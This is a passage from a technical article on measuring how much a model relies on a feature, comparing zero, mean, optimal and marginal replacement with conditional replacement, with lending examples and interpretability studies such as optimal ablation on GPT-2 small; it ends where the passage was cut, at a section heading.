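# Fixed-Value and Conditional Replacement in Tests of Feature Reliance

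## Measuring reliance by replacing a feature

Feature reliance is how much a trained model's output, or the accuracy of that output, depends on one of the model's inputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) lists practical reasons for measuring it: to find out which inputs must be recorded with high precision, to make an opaque model easier to inspect, and to work out when the model may fail. The usual test replaces the value of one input, keeps the others unchanged, and records how much the output or the error changes.

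The result depends on the replacement value. Some tests use zero, an average or a random draw, regardless of the other features' values. Others use a value consistent with those features. The two kinds of test can give very different results on the same model, and researchers disagree about which to use.

A lending model might take two numbers about each applicant, monthly income and monthly spending, and return a credit score. Income and spending are the model's features. In general, a feature is one coordinate of a function's input.

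### Why a model needs a value in every slot

We cannot test how much the lending model relies on income by running it without income, because the model is a formula that multiplies, adds and compares two numbers, and it has no value when one of them is missing. If a piece of software accepts a blank, its programmers have already chosen a number or a rule to replace it.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) formalize this in *Explaining by Removing*. Write $x_S$ for the values of the features in some set $S$. Running a model $f$ on $x_S$ alone requires a second function $F(x_S)$ that ignores the features outside $S$ and agrees with $f$ when $S$ contains every feature. Infinitely many functions $F$ meet these two conditions for any one $f$, so the analyst has to choose how $F$ behaves when features are missing. Covert and colleagues identified 26 existing methods that work by removing features.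 These methods replace the missing values with zeros, default values, random draws from the data or the output of a generative model, among other things. A few of them do not fully remove the features. For example, blurring part of a photograph violates the first condition because a mountain is still visible through the blur.

One way around the problem is to train a second model without the feature and compare it with the first. Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models cannot measure how much either one relies on a feature, and they call what it does measure "algorithm reliance". The lending case supports their objection. Without income, the training procedure would probably put more weight on spending, which carries much of the same information, and the second model might do nearly as well as the first. In that case, the bank would learn that it could have managed without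 income, but not how its current model uses income.

### The reliance score

So the test keeps the one model and supplies a value. Let $X_j$ be the feature under test, $X_{-j}$ the other features, $Y$ the true outcome (whether the borrower repaid, say) and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Write $\tilde{X}_j$ for the replacement. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use this template, with $R_j$ here for the score:

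$$R_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j})\right)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over applicants and, if the replacement is random, over the random draws. The reliance score $R_j$ of feature $j$ is the expected loss with the feature replaced minus the expected loss with its true value. This is a single-feature test because only $X_j$ changes. The formula does not specify how to choose $\tilde{X}_j$, so each rule for choosing it defines its own score.

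Sometimes nobody has the true outcomes, or the interest lies in the output itself. Covert and colleagues describe methods that compare the output after removal with the model's own original output, so that no labels are necessary. With squared error the score becomes

$$D_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}) - f(X_j, X_{-j})\right)^2\right]$$

$D_j$ squares the change in output for each random draw and then averages the squares, whereas some methods average the output over all the draws before squaring the change. For any one applicant, $D_j$ is larger by the variance of the output across draws, so two analysts can use the same replacement rule and still report different numbers.

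Under squared-error loss the two scores are close relatives. The error after replacement is the original error plus the change in output, and squaring that sum gives

$$R_j = D_j + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))\left(f(X) - f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\right)\right]$$

The last term is zero if $f(X)$ equals the average outcome among applicants with features $X$ and the replacement carries no further information about $Y$. For a model that fits badly, the scores can have opposite signs, because $D_j$ is never negative, while $R_j$ is negative whenever the replacement improves the predictions.

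Both formulas give one number for a whole population. Without the average over applicants, the same subtraction gives a score for a single input. Lecture slides from CUSO, an association of universities in French-speaking Switzerland, give an example with a forest of decision trees. With the data intact, 10% of the trees misclassify one case. Randomly shuffling the first variable's values raises that to 11%, and shuffling the last variable's values raises it to 35%, so for that case the first variable scores 1 percentage point and the last scores 25. For another case, the first variable might score higher than the last. In a tree from the same slides, the level of alkaline phosphate matters only for cases with intermediate protein levels, so its average score understates its effect on those cases and overstates it on the rest.

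The features can also be activations inside the model. Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, and the later layers compute the model's output from them. The later layers are therefore a function whose features are those activations. Each activation has a value on every input and is correlated with others in its layer, so the same template applies.

### Which combinations can occur

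Income and spending are correlated, since people who earn more tend to spend more. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose nearly all applicants spend between 70% and 100% of what they earn. The marginal distribution of spending is its spread across all applicants, whatever their income, and might run from 1,000 to 10,000 a month. The conditional distribution of spending given an income of 2,000 is its spread among applicants who earn 2,000, and runs only from about 1,400 to 2,000.

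The support of the data is the set of value pairs that can occur. An income of 2,000 with spending of 9,000 lies outside the support, or is very rare among applicants. Such a pair is an off-distribution input. The model still returns a credit score for it, but little or nothing in the training data determined that score.

With these notions the two families of replacement have exact definitions. A forced replacement is any replacement chosen without regard to the other features' values on that input. It may be a constant, such as zero or the feature's average, or a random draw from the marginal distribution, in which case it is a marginal replacement. A conditional replacement comes from the feature's distribution given the other features. In the notation of Ewald and colleagues, the two random versions are

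$$\text{marginal:}\quad \tilde{X}_j \sim P(X_j), \quad \tilde{X}_j \text{ independent of } (X_{-j}, Y)$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \tilde{X}_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}), \quad \tilde{X}_j \text{ independent of } Y \text{ given } X_{-j}$$

If an applicant earns 2,000, the marginal rule replaces her spending with that of any applicant, while the conditional rule replaces it with that of another applicant who earns 2,000. The conditioning set is the set of features used to reconstruct the replaced one, and it need not include all the other features. If it is empty, the conditional rule is the same as the marginal rule. Choosing the constant for fixed-value replacement and estimating a conditional distribution from limited data are separate problems.

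If income and spending were independent, the conditional distribution would equal the marginal one at every income, and the two rules would be identical. Zero correlation is not enough, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other along a curve. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) therefore call independent features the best case for this kind of analysis, but features in real data are seldom independent.

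Unused features are easy to confuse with redundant ones. A feature is unused if changing its value never changes the function's output, whatever values the other features have. If the lending formula has no term for the applicant's height, height is unused, and anyone with the formula could establish this without seeing any applicants. A feature is redundant if an analyst can reconstruct it, exactly or almost exactly, from the other features. If everybody spends exactly 80% of their income, spending is redundant whatever model the bank uses. The hard cases are redundant features that the model uses.

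### From permutation importance to model reliance

Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance, the best-known test of this kind, together with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. According to SAS's documentation, *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman originally took the cases not used to grow a tree, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and compared the loss before and after. Shuffling preserves the variable's marginal distribution but breaks all its links with the other features, so permutation importance is a marginal replacement. Breiman first used misclassification as the loss. In 2003 he and Adele Cutler withdrew it as too volatile with many variables and recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the forest assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class.

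Fisher and colleagues detached the idea from forests and gave it a definition for any fixed model. Take two applicants, $a$ and $b$, independently from the same population. Keep $b$'s outcome and other features, and insert $a$'s value of the feature under test. In the notation of the template, with a superscript for the applicant who supplies each value, the "switched" loss and the ordinary loss are

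$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y^{b}, f(X_j^{a}, X_{-j}^{b})\right)\right], \qquad e_{\text{orig}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j})\right)\right]$$

and model reliance is their ratio, $MR(f) = e_{\text{switch}}(f) / e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when someone scrambles the feature, and a value of 1 that the loss stays the same. Values below 1 are possible but odd. They arise, for instance, when a model treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated although the correlation is negative, so that scrambling the feature helps. In many such cases there is another model that gains nothing from the feature and predicts at least as well.

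Model reliance also has a difference form, $e_{\text{switch}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f)$, which is the score $R_j$ under marginal replacement. Dong and Rudin (2020) give both forms in *Variable Importance Clouds* and say the choice depends on the application. The ratio has no units, which makes it convenient for comparing problems. However, it is the same whether loss rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 10 to 20, and it has no finite value for a model with zero original error.

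The estimate also differs a little from Breiman's. He used a single random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one applicant's feature with another applicant's remaining data. For 1,000 applicants that makes 999,000 pairings, and the result does not depend on a random shuffle. When this takes too much computation, they split the sample in half and exchange the feature between the halves.

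### Explaining the function or explaining the data

A reliance score can be used to study a model or the data it was fitted to. A rejected applicant wants to know how the bank's formula led to that decision. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to know which genes carry information about the disease, and may not care about the formula, since many others would have fitted equally well. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of explanation "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and pair them with marginal and conditional replacement respectively.

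Chen and colleagues tested the pairing with Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a feature over all possible orders of revealing the features. They used records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub to train a logistic regression that predicts default. They then ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set the top features in each ranking to their averages one by one. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster than following the conditional one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because setting a feature to its average is itself a forced replacement, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals the change that this replacement produces. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for the result.

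In their second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. But when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values did about as well as conditional values had done on the Lasso, in a small fraction of the computing time. So even for questions about the data, an analyst can change the type of model as well as the replacement rule.

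Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, draw a finer distinction between the fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it and the process that generated the data. Analysts cannot always choose between explaining the model and explaining the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have a dataset and a model's predictions but cannot query the model, and who can therefore explain only the data. Neither purpose is causal. If an applicant's salary rose, her spending would probably rise too, and a score computed with spending held fixed does not describe that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that such scores become causal only under assumptions that analysts rarely state.

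### One model, two scores

A small example from Ewald and colleagues, adapted here to lending, shows the disagreement precisely. Suppose that every applicant spends exactly what she earns, the model returns income minus spending, and the outcome is independent of both. Income and the outcome are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The model then returns 0 for every applicant, and its expected squared error is 1.

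Now replace income with a random applicant's income. The error becomes a sum of three independent terms, each with variance 1, so the expected squared error rises to 3. The reliance score is 2, or 3 in ratio form. Dong and Rudin have a formula for linear models that shows where this comes from. If $\beta_k$ is the weight on feature $k$, the difference form of model reliance is

$$2\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_j) - 2\beta_j \sum_{k \neq j} \beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)$$

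where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, correlation before rescaling. The first term is zero here, because income does not predict the outcome. The whole score of 2 comes from the second term, from the link between income and spending that the replacement broke.

Conditional replacement can only use an income that is possible given the applicant's spending. The only such income is her own, so the replacement changes nothing and the score is 0.

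The formula uses income, since adding one unit of income while spending stays fixed raises the output by one unit. Yet among applicants who can exist, the output is the same at every income. The two replacement rules give the same model scores of 2 and 0, and the question is which score, if either, measures how much the model relies on income.

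## Replacing a feature with a fixed value

The simplest forced replacement gives every applicant the same income. Call that income $a$. How far the model's output moves depends on $a$, so the score is a curve:

$$g_j(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f(X), f(a, X_{-j})\right)\right]$$

With squared error, $g_j(a)$ is the output-based score $D_j$ for the constant $a$. The common forced replacements all take their scores from this function. Zero replacement uses $g_j(0)$, and mean replacement uses $g_j(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the feature's average. Marginal replacement draws $a$ at random from the feature's values in the data and averages $g_j(a)$ over the draws. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant that minimizes $g_j(a)$.

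Suppose the feature has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and enters the model only through a term $w x_j$. Replacing the feature with a fixed value $a$ changes the output by $w(a - X_j)$, and the average square of that change is $g_j(a) = w^2\left(\sigma^2 + (a - \mu)^2\right)$. This is a parabola in $a$ with its lowest point at $a = \mu$.

| Replacement | Score | Score for a linear term $w x_j$ |
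|---|---|---|
| Zero | $g_j(0)$ | $w^2(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$ |
| Mean | $g_j(\mu)$ | $w^2\sigma^2$ |
| Marginal draw | $\mathbb{E}[g_j(\tilde{X}_j)]$ | $2w^2\sigma^2$ |
| Best constant | $\min_a g_j(a)$ | $w^2\sigma^2$ |

In the model that returned income minus spending, $w = 1$, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The mean and the best constant are therefore both zero. Replacing income with zero scores 1, and replacing it with a random applicant's income scores 2. No forced replacement can score less than 1 here, although conditional replacement scored 0.

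### Why zero is not neutral

A model uses a zero as it would any other number, even though a programmer who sets a feature to zero usually means to switch it off. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so replacing the real value with zero gives the model the input of a dying patient.

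The meaning of zero also depends on where the scale starts. Take a model of crop yield that reads the temperature in degrees Celsius and has a linear term $w x_j$ and a bias $b$. To convert it to kelvin, we add $c = 273.15$ to every temperature and subtract $wc$ from the bias. The new model $f'$ predicts exactly the same yield for every field. In general, such a shift gives

$$f'(x_j + c, x_{-j}) = f(x_j, x_{-j}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f'(0, x_{-j}) = f(-c, x_{-j})$$

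Setting the shifted feature to zero has the same effect as setting the original feature to $-c$. The zero-replacement score therefore changes from $g_j(0)$ to $g_j(-c)$, and we can get any score on the curve by choosing the units. If the temperature has a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 8, and $w = 1$, the score is 289 in Celsius and about 83,000 in kelvin. Replacing the feature with its mean gives 64 in both, because the mean shifts with the data, as do random draws and the best constant.

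Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this shift on two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first network read pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second read the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. To cancel a shift $m$ in the inputs, the researchers changed the first layer's biases from $b_1$ to $b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$ and kept all the weights. The two networks then gave identical outputs on every image, with 98.3% accuracy. The researchers scored the pixels with integrated gradients, a method that compares an image with a reference image. When the reference was all zeros, the two networks got different pixel scores, because zero was black for the first network and white for the second.

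A reference that was black in both encodings fixed this. But the black reference also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift and corrected the biases again. A reference computed pixel by pixel from the data, such as the average image, would have shifted by the same pattern.

When a feature is replaced with zero, its score can also depend on how its categories are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With zero as the replacement value, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep his prediction the same. Replacing gender with its mean gives the same score under both codes.

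The same shift can be applied to activations, because the next layer's bias can absorb it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which removes parts of language models by setting their outputs to zero, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" for this reason and repeats its main tests with the mean. Li and Janson accept zero replacement as valid for networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as missing information. They do not recommend retraining a network with dropout to test it. Retraining changes the network under study, and dropout spreads each computation over many components, which makes each one look less important.

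### What the mean leaves in place

We can split an activation $A$ into its mean and its deviation from the mean, $A = \mu + (A - \mu)$. The next layer multiplies it by a weight and adds a bias:

$$wA + b = w(A - \mu) + (b + w\mu)$$

The part $w\mu$ is the same on every input, so it acts as an extra bias and carries no information about any particular input. Mean replacement removes the deviation from the mean and keeps this constant, while zero replacement removes both. For a linear term, the two scores differ by exactly $w^2\mu^2$. In a real network, the later layers are not linear, so the two effects do not add up, but the constant can still account for most of a zero-replacement score.

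*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares replacement values in networks that represent an image as a list of vectors. Most of the vectors stand for patches of the image, one summarizes the whole image, and four "registers" stand for no part of it and give the network room for intermediate results. Setting the registers to zero in one model, DINOv3, cut its accuracy on a 1,000-class image task from 62.0% to 25.4%. When the registers were instead replaced with their average, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with the registers of a different image, accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a point of 62.0%. Someone who ran only the zeroing test would therefore have overestimated how much the network relies on what the registers contain.

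Replacing the summary vector with its mean, by contrast, was as damaging as replacing it with zero, and both left accuracy at 0.1%, which is chance. So the network needs the image-specific part of the summary vector, but in the registers it needs only plausible values. To check whether the milder replacements had any effect on the network, Parodi and colleagues compared the patch vectors before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In the older DINOv2 it fell to about 0.95, so the replacements clearly had an effect there. In DINOv3 it stayed at 0.998 or above, so the registers' image-specific content hardly reached the patches. They kept the networks frozen and leave open whether registers matter more after fine-tuning.

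Choosing between zero and the mean matters little when the mean is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages language models by overwriting weights rather than activations. Because the average weight is tiny, replacing weights with the mean has almost the same effect as replacing them with zero. An effect can also be large enough to appear under any replacement rule. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that sees worked sums in which every answer is one too high, and learns to add one itself. The study removes a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word position to another. Whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value matched to each prompt, the model stopped adding one and gave the ordinary sum every time.

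Many researchers still report only zero replacement. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of attention heads that had become active when two language models learned step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, while the larger model's rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads interfere with the model's reasoning. They may be right, but zeroing also removes each head's constant output. Replacing each head's output with its mean would show how much of the change came from losing that constant.

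Replacing values with zeros can disrupt a prediction less than other replacements do. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps only a small circuit, a set of components that supposedly produces a given prediction, and replaces the values in the rest of the network. The circuit still produced the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. When the values inside the circuit were replaced instead, the results for the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points.

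Using the mean also has problems. For a feature such as sex, coded 0 or 1, the mean is a fraction that no applicant has as a value. When the model is not linear in the feature, the output at the average value can be far from the average output. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the model is linear in the component, with coefficients independent of the component's value. Without linearity, they show, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

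### Random draws as an average over reference values

Marginal replacement uses only values that somebody actually has. With $n$ applicants, whose values of the feature are $x_j^{(1)}, \dots, x_j^{(n)}$, its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_j\left(x_j^{(i)}\right)$$

Each term is the score for one fixed value, so marginal replacement gives the average result of $n$ fixed-value tests. (This sum also pairs each applicant with her own value, which makes a negligible difference when $n$ is large.) Chen, Covert and colleagues show that the marginal version of Shapley values is also an average, taken over versions that each compare with one fixed row of data.

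Replacing a feature with a random draw removes its information about this applicant, as replacing it with the mean does, but also inserts information about another applicant. For a linear term, the score is the expected square of $w(\tilde{X}_j - X_j)$, which is $w^2\sigma^2 + w^2\sigma^2$. One half comes from removing the applicant's own deviation from the mean and the other from adding another applicant's. If the analyst averages the outputs over the draws before squaring, the other applicants' deviations cancel and a linear model gets the same score as with mean replacement.

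Sturmfels and colleagues show on photographs why one might want to average. They also used integrated gradients. If $x$ is the image and $x'$ the reference, or baseline, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. All the pixels change together, so this is not a single-feature test, but it still needs a replacement value for every pixel. The pix
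els' scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the choice of baseline also determines their total.

The factor in front of the integral is zero wherever a pixel equals its baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, however much the network used them. Any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives on an ImageNet classifier, and the pixels that stood out changed with the baseline. Using the image furthest from the original avoids the problem for every colour, but that image still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives more credit to fine detail than to smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes. Random noise can match a pixel by chance. Averaging over many images from the training data largely avoids the problem but takes more computation.

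They then tried to find out which baseline was best, but did not pick one. For 1,000 images, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how fast the network's output for the correct class fell. Baselines taken from the training images or from uniform noise did well. So did the blurred baseline, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them. A weakness of this test is that a baseline may do well simply because it resembles the rule used to replace the removed pixels.

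With averaging, the analyst still has to choose a reference population, even though there is no single reference value to pick. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that comparing an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men answers a different question from comparing it with everybody's.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start by asking how well the rest of a network could have done without a given component, which may be a single activation or a whole vector of them that the test replaces together. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of false information. A spoofed network may treat the input as a different one, or it may end up in a state that no training input ever produced, because the inserted value contradicts the rest of the activations.

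They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. It gives the correct label a probability of 1. If it lost the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new prediction from the original one, would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even when the inserted value is one the component normally takes.

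Spoofing inflates the score if the aim is to measure deletion. Li and Janson define a total ablation as replacing the component with a constant or random value that is independent of the input $X$. Zero, the mean and a draw from an unrelated input all qualify. Adding noise to the original value does not, because the result still depends on that value. Conditional replacement does not qualify either, because its value depends on the other features.

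Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the particular input. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage cannot come from the deletion. Li and Janson therefore use the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage, and call this optimal ablation. In the notation above, $a^*$ minimizes $g_j$.

The proof that no total ablation can beat it is short. Let $\tilde{A}$ be any replacement value independent of $X$, and let $\Delta$ be the resulting loss gap, the expected loss against the model's own original output. Average first over the inputs, with the replacement held at $\tilde{A} = a$. Because $\tilde{A}$ is independent of $X$, fixing it does not change the distribution of the inputs, and this first average is just $g_j(a)$. Then average over $\tilde{A}$:

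$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{A}}\left[g_j(\tilde{A})\right] \geq \min_a g_j(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it. This argument holds only under independence, which is why conditional replacement can go lower. Li and Janson conclude that their constant is the only answer to their question.

### Optimal ablation on GPT-2 small

For most networks there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct continuation is "John". Li and Janson replaced each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn.

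Counterfactual ablation, the standard of comparison, replaces the component's value with its value from the same sentence with different random names. Only the information about the names changes, so the inserted value should conflict less with the rest of the network. In the table, "resample" is marginal replacement with a value from another prompt, and "counterfactual mean" is the component's average value over the prompts with changed names.

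| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than the zero, mean and resample gaps, as long as the search for the constant succeeds. The experiment shows how much smaller it is. For the median component, a better constant removed nearly nine tenths of the zero-replacement score, and on Li and Janson's reasoning all of the removed part was spoofing. Even the mean, which is the best constant for a linear model, gave three times the optimal gap.

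The rank correlations help show whether the low scores still identify the right components. Optimal ablation's ranking was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, and zero replacement's was by far the least similar. This is good evidence against zero replacement, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, as Li and Janson themselves argue. It leaves some information about the prompt in place and can also spoof, since it inserts the wrong names. That may explain why the average counterfactual gap in the table is more than eight times the optimal one, even though the two gaps are nearly equal for the median component. The difference in averages must come from a minority of components with large gaps, and the components that carry the names are likely candidates.

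Li and Janson also compared circuits for the same task, including one that other researchers had built by hand after closely studying how the model solves it. When the parts outside a circuit were set to their optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's. Under the other replacement rules, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower than the handmade circuit's. If the handmade circuit does contain the important parts, its higher loss under the other rules came from something else, presumably false information from the parts outside it.

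Li and Janson concede that the method may leave some spoofing, since a component that always gives strong and exact information may have no value that means "unknown". They also concede that a well-chosen constant might steer the network onto a backup route it did not use before, which would give a low score to a component that the network normally uses. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The constant also depends on the data used to find it. A constant fitted to prompts about Mary and John can still carry the information that the prompt is this kind of sentence, because that is true of every prompt in the set. The score then measures how much the component helps to distinguish these prompts, but not how much it helps the network recognize the task. Mean replacement over the same prompts has the same limitation.

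*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for methods that find circuits, includes optimal ablation among its replacement rules. It trains each constant for at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves, which guards against overfitting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation as an alternative to replacing with zero but uses the mean for its check.

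### The case for forced replacement

For an unused feature, the curve $g_j$ is flat at zero, so the feature scores exactly 0 under every forced replacement, however strongly it correlates with other features. A conditional test of one feature also gives 0, because it changes only an input that the model ignores. But when the analyst removes several features at once, as Shapley values require, an unused feature still scores 0 under forced replacement but can receive a nonzero score under conditional replacement.

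With random draws, we can also infer from a score $D_j$ of 0 that the output stays the same for practically every pairing of one applicant's value with another applicant's remaining features. A developer can use this test to find out whether a medical model uses body mass index or only weight, even though the two are closely correlated. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values for this kind of debugging.

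Forced replacement is a controlled experiment on the program, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of why income and spending are correlated. She also needs very little data. Replacing a feature with zero requires none, replacing it with its mean requires one average, and a random sample of rows gives an unbiased estimate for marginal replacement. A conditional test requires an estimate of the feature's distribution given all the other features, and errors in that estimate are hard to check because nobody knows the true distribution.

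The argument is stronger inside a network because, as Li and Janson point out, the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value. A replacement consistent with all of them would be close to the original value, so the test would find no reliance on any neuron. Forced replacement produces a measurable effect, but only by giving later layers combinations of values that they may never have received in training.

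## Reconstructing a feature from the others

Conditional replacement avoids such combinations by choosing a value that fits the rest of the input. Take an applicant who earns 2,000 a month and spends 1,900. To measure how much the lending model relies on her spending, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Estimate how spending varies among applicants with the same income.
2. Draw a value from that distribution, say 1,550.
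3. Run the unchanged model on an income of 2,000 and spending of 1,550, and record the change in the output or the loss.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and average the changes.

The result is a score for this one applicant. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, define it for a general loss. With squared error it is

$$D_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tilde{X}_j, x_{-j}) - f(x)\right)^2\right], \qquad \tilde{X}_j \sim P(X_j \mid x_{-j})$$

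Averaging $D_j(x)$ over all applicants gives the output-based score $D_j$ under conditional replacement. Wang and colleagues apply this score to a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the hour, the weather, the season and whether it is a working day. Marginal replacement draws temperatures from the same pool all year, so a July afternoon can get a January temperature, whereas conditional replacement draws temperatures from a distribution that shifts with the season.

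Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of model reliance. They again exchange the feature between two applicants $a$ and $b$, but only if the two have identical values of all the other features:

$$e_{\text{cond}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y^b, f(X_j^a, X_{-j}^b)\right) \,\middle|\, X_{-j}^a = X_{-j}^b = X_{-j}\right]$$

Conditional model reliance is the ratio $e_{\text{cond}}(f)/e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. For example, if a model predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, which tend to rise together, the ratio for wealth measures how much the model relies on information that comes only from wealth. The better age predicts wealth, the lower the ratio, all else being equal.

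### The part the others do not supply

We can split the feature into the value we would expect from the others and a remainder, $X_j = \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}] + U$. Conditional replacement keeps the expected value and draws a new remainder. For a linear term $w x_j$, the output changes by $w(\tilde{U} - U)$, and the average square of that change is

$$D_j = 2w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})\right]$$

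If the model's inputs are two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of one given the other is $1 - \rho^2$ and the score is $2w^2(1 - \rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, the score is 0.38.

The factor of 2 has the same origin as in marginal replacement. Wang and colleagues give the general form for squared error:

$$D_j(x) = \mathrm{Var}\left[f(\tilde{X}_j, x_{-j})\right] + \left(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{X}_j, x_{-j})\right]\right)^2$$

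They call the first term dispersion and the second displacement. Dispersion is large when the plausible values of the feature lead to very different outputs. Displacement is large when the applicant's own output is far from the average of those outputs. An applicant whose spending is typical for her income can have zero displacement and still have a high score. The two terms have the same average over the whole population.

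A score of 0 for an applicant can have three causes. The model may not use the feature for her, the other features may determine its value exactly, or all its plausible values may give the same output. The score alone does not show which cause applies.

### A random draw or the average value

A single regression can estimate the conditional mean, which is the feature's average value given the others. Inserting this value instead of making random draws works only for the average output of a linear model.

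Let $f(x) = x_1^2$, with $x_1$ standard normal and independent of $x_2$. The conditional mean of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is then 0 for every input, and replacing $x_1$ with it gives an output of $0^2 = 0$, the lowest the model can produce. If we instead draw values of $x_1$, run the model on each and average the outputs, we get $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] = 1$, which is the model's average output.

The scores differ as well. Inserting the mean gives an average squared change of $\mathbb{E}[X_1^4] = 3$. Averaging the outputs over the draws and then squaring the change gives the variance of $X_1^2$, which is 2. Squaring the change for each draw and then averaging gives $D_j = 4$. The last two scores differ by a factor of 2, and an analyst could report either as "conditional importance", so readers need to know which one she computed.

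The conditional mean can also be a value that nobody has. If half the applicants at some income pay rent and the other half own their homes outright, their average housing cost matches neither group, so the test still gives the model an off-distribution input.

### Estimating the distribution

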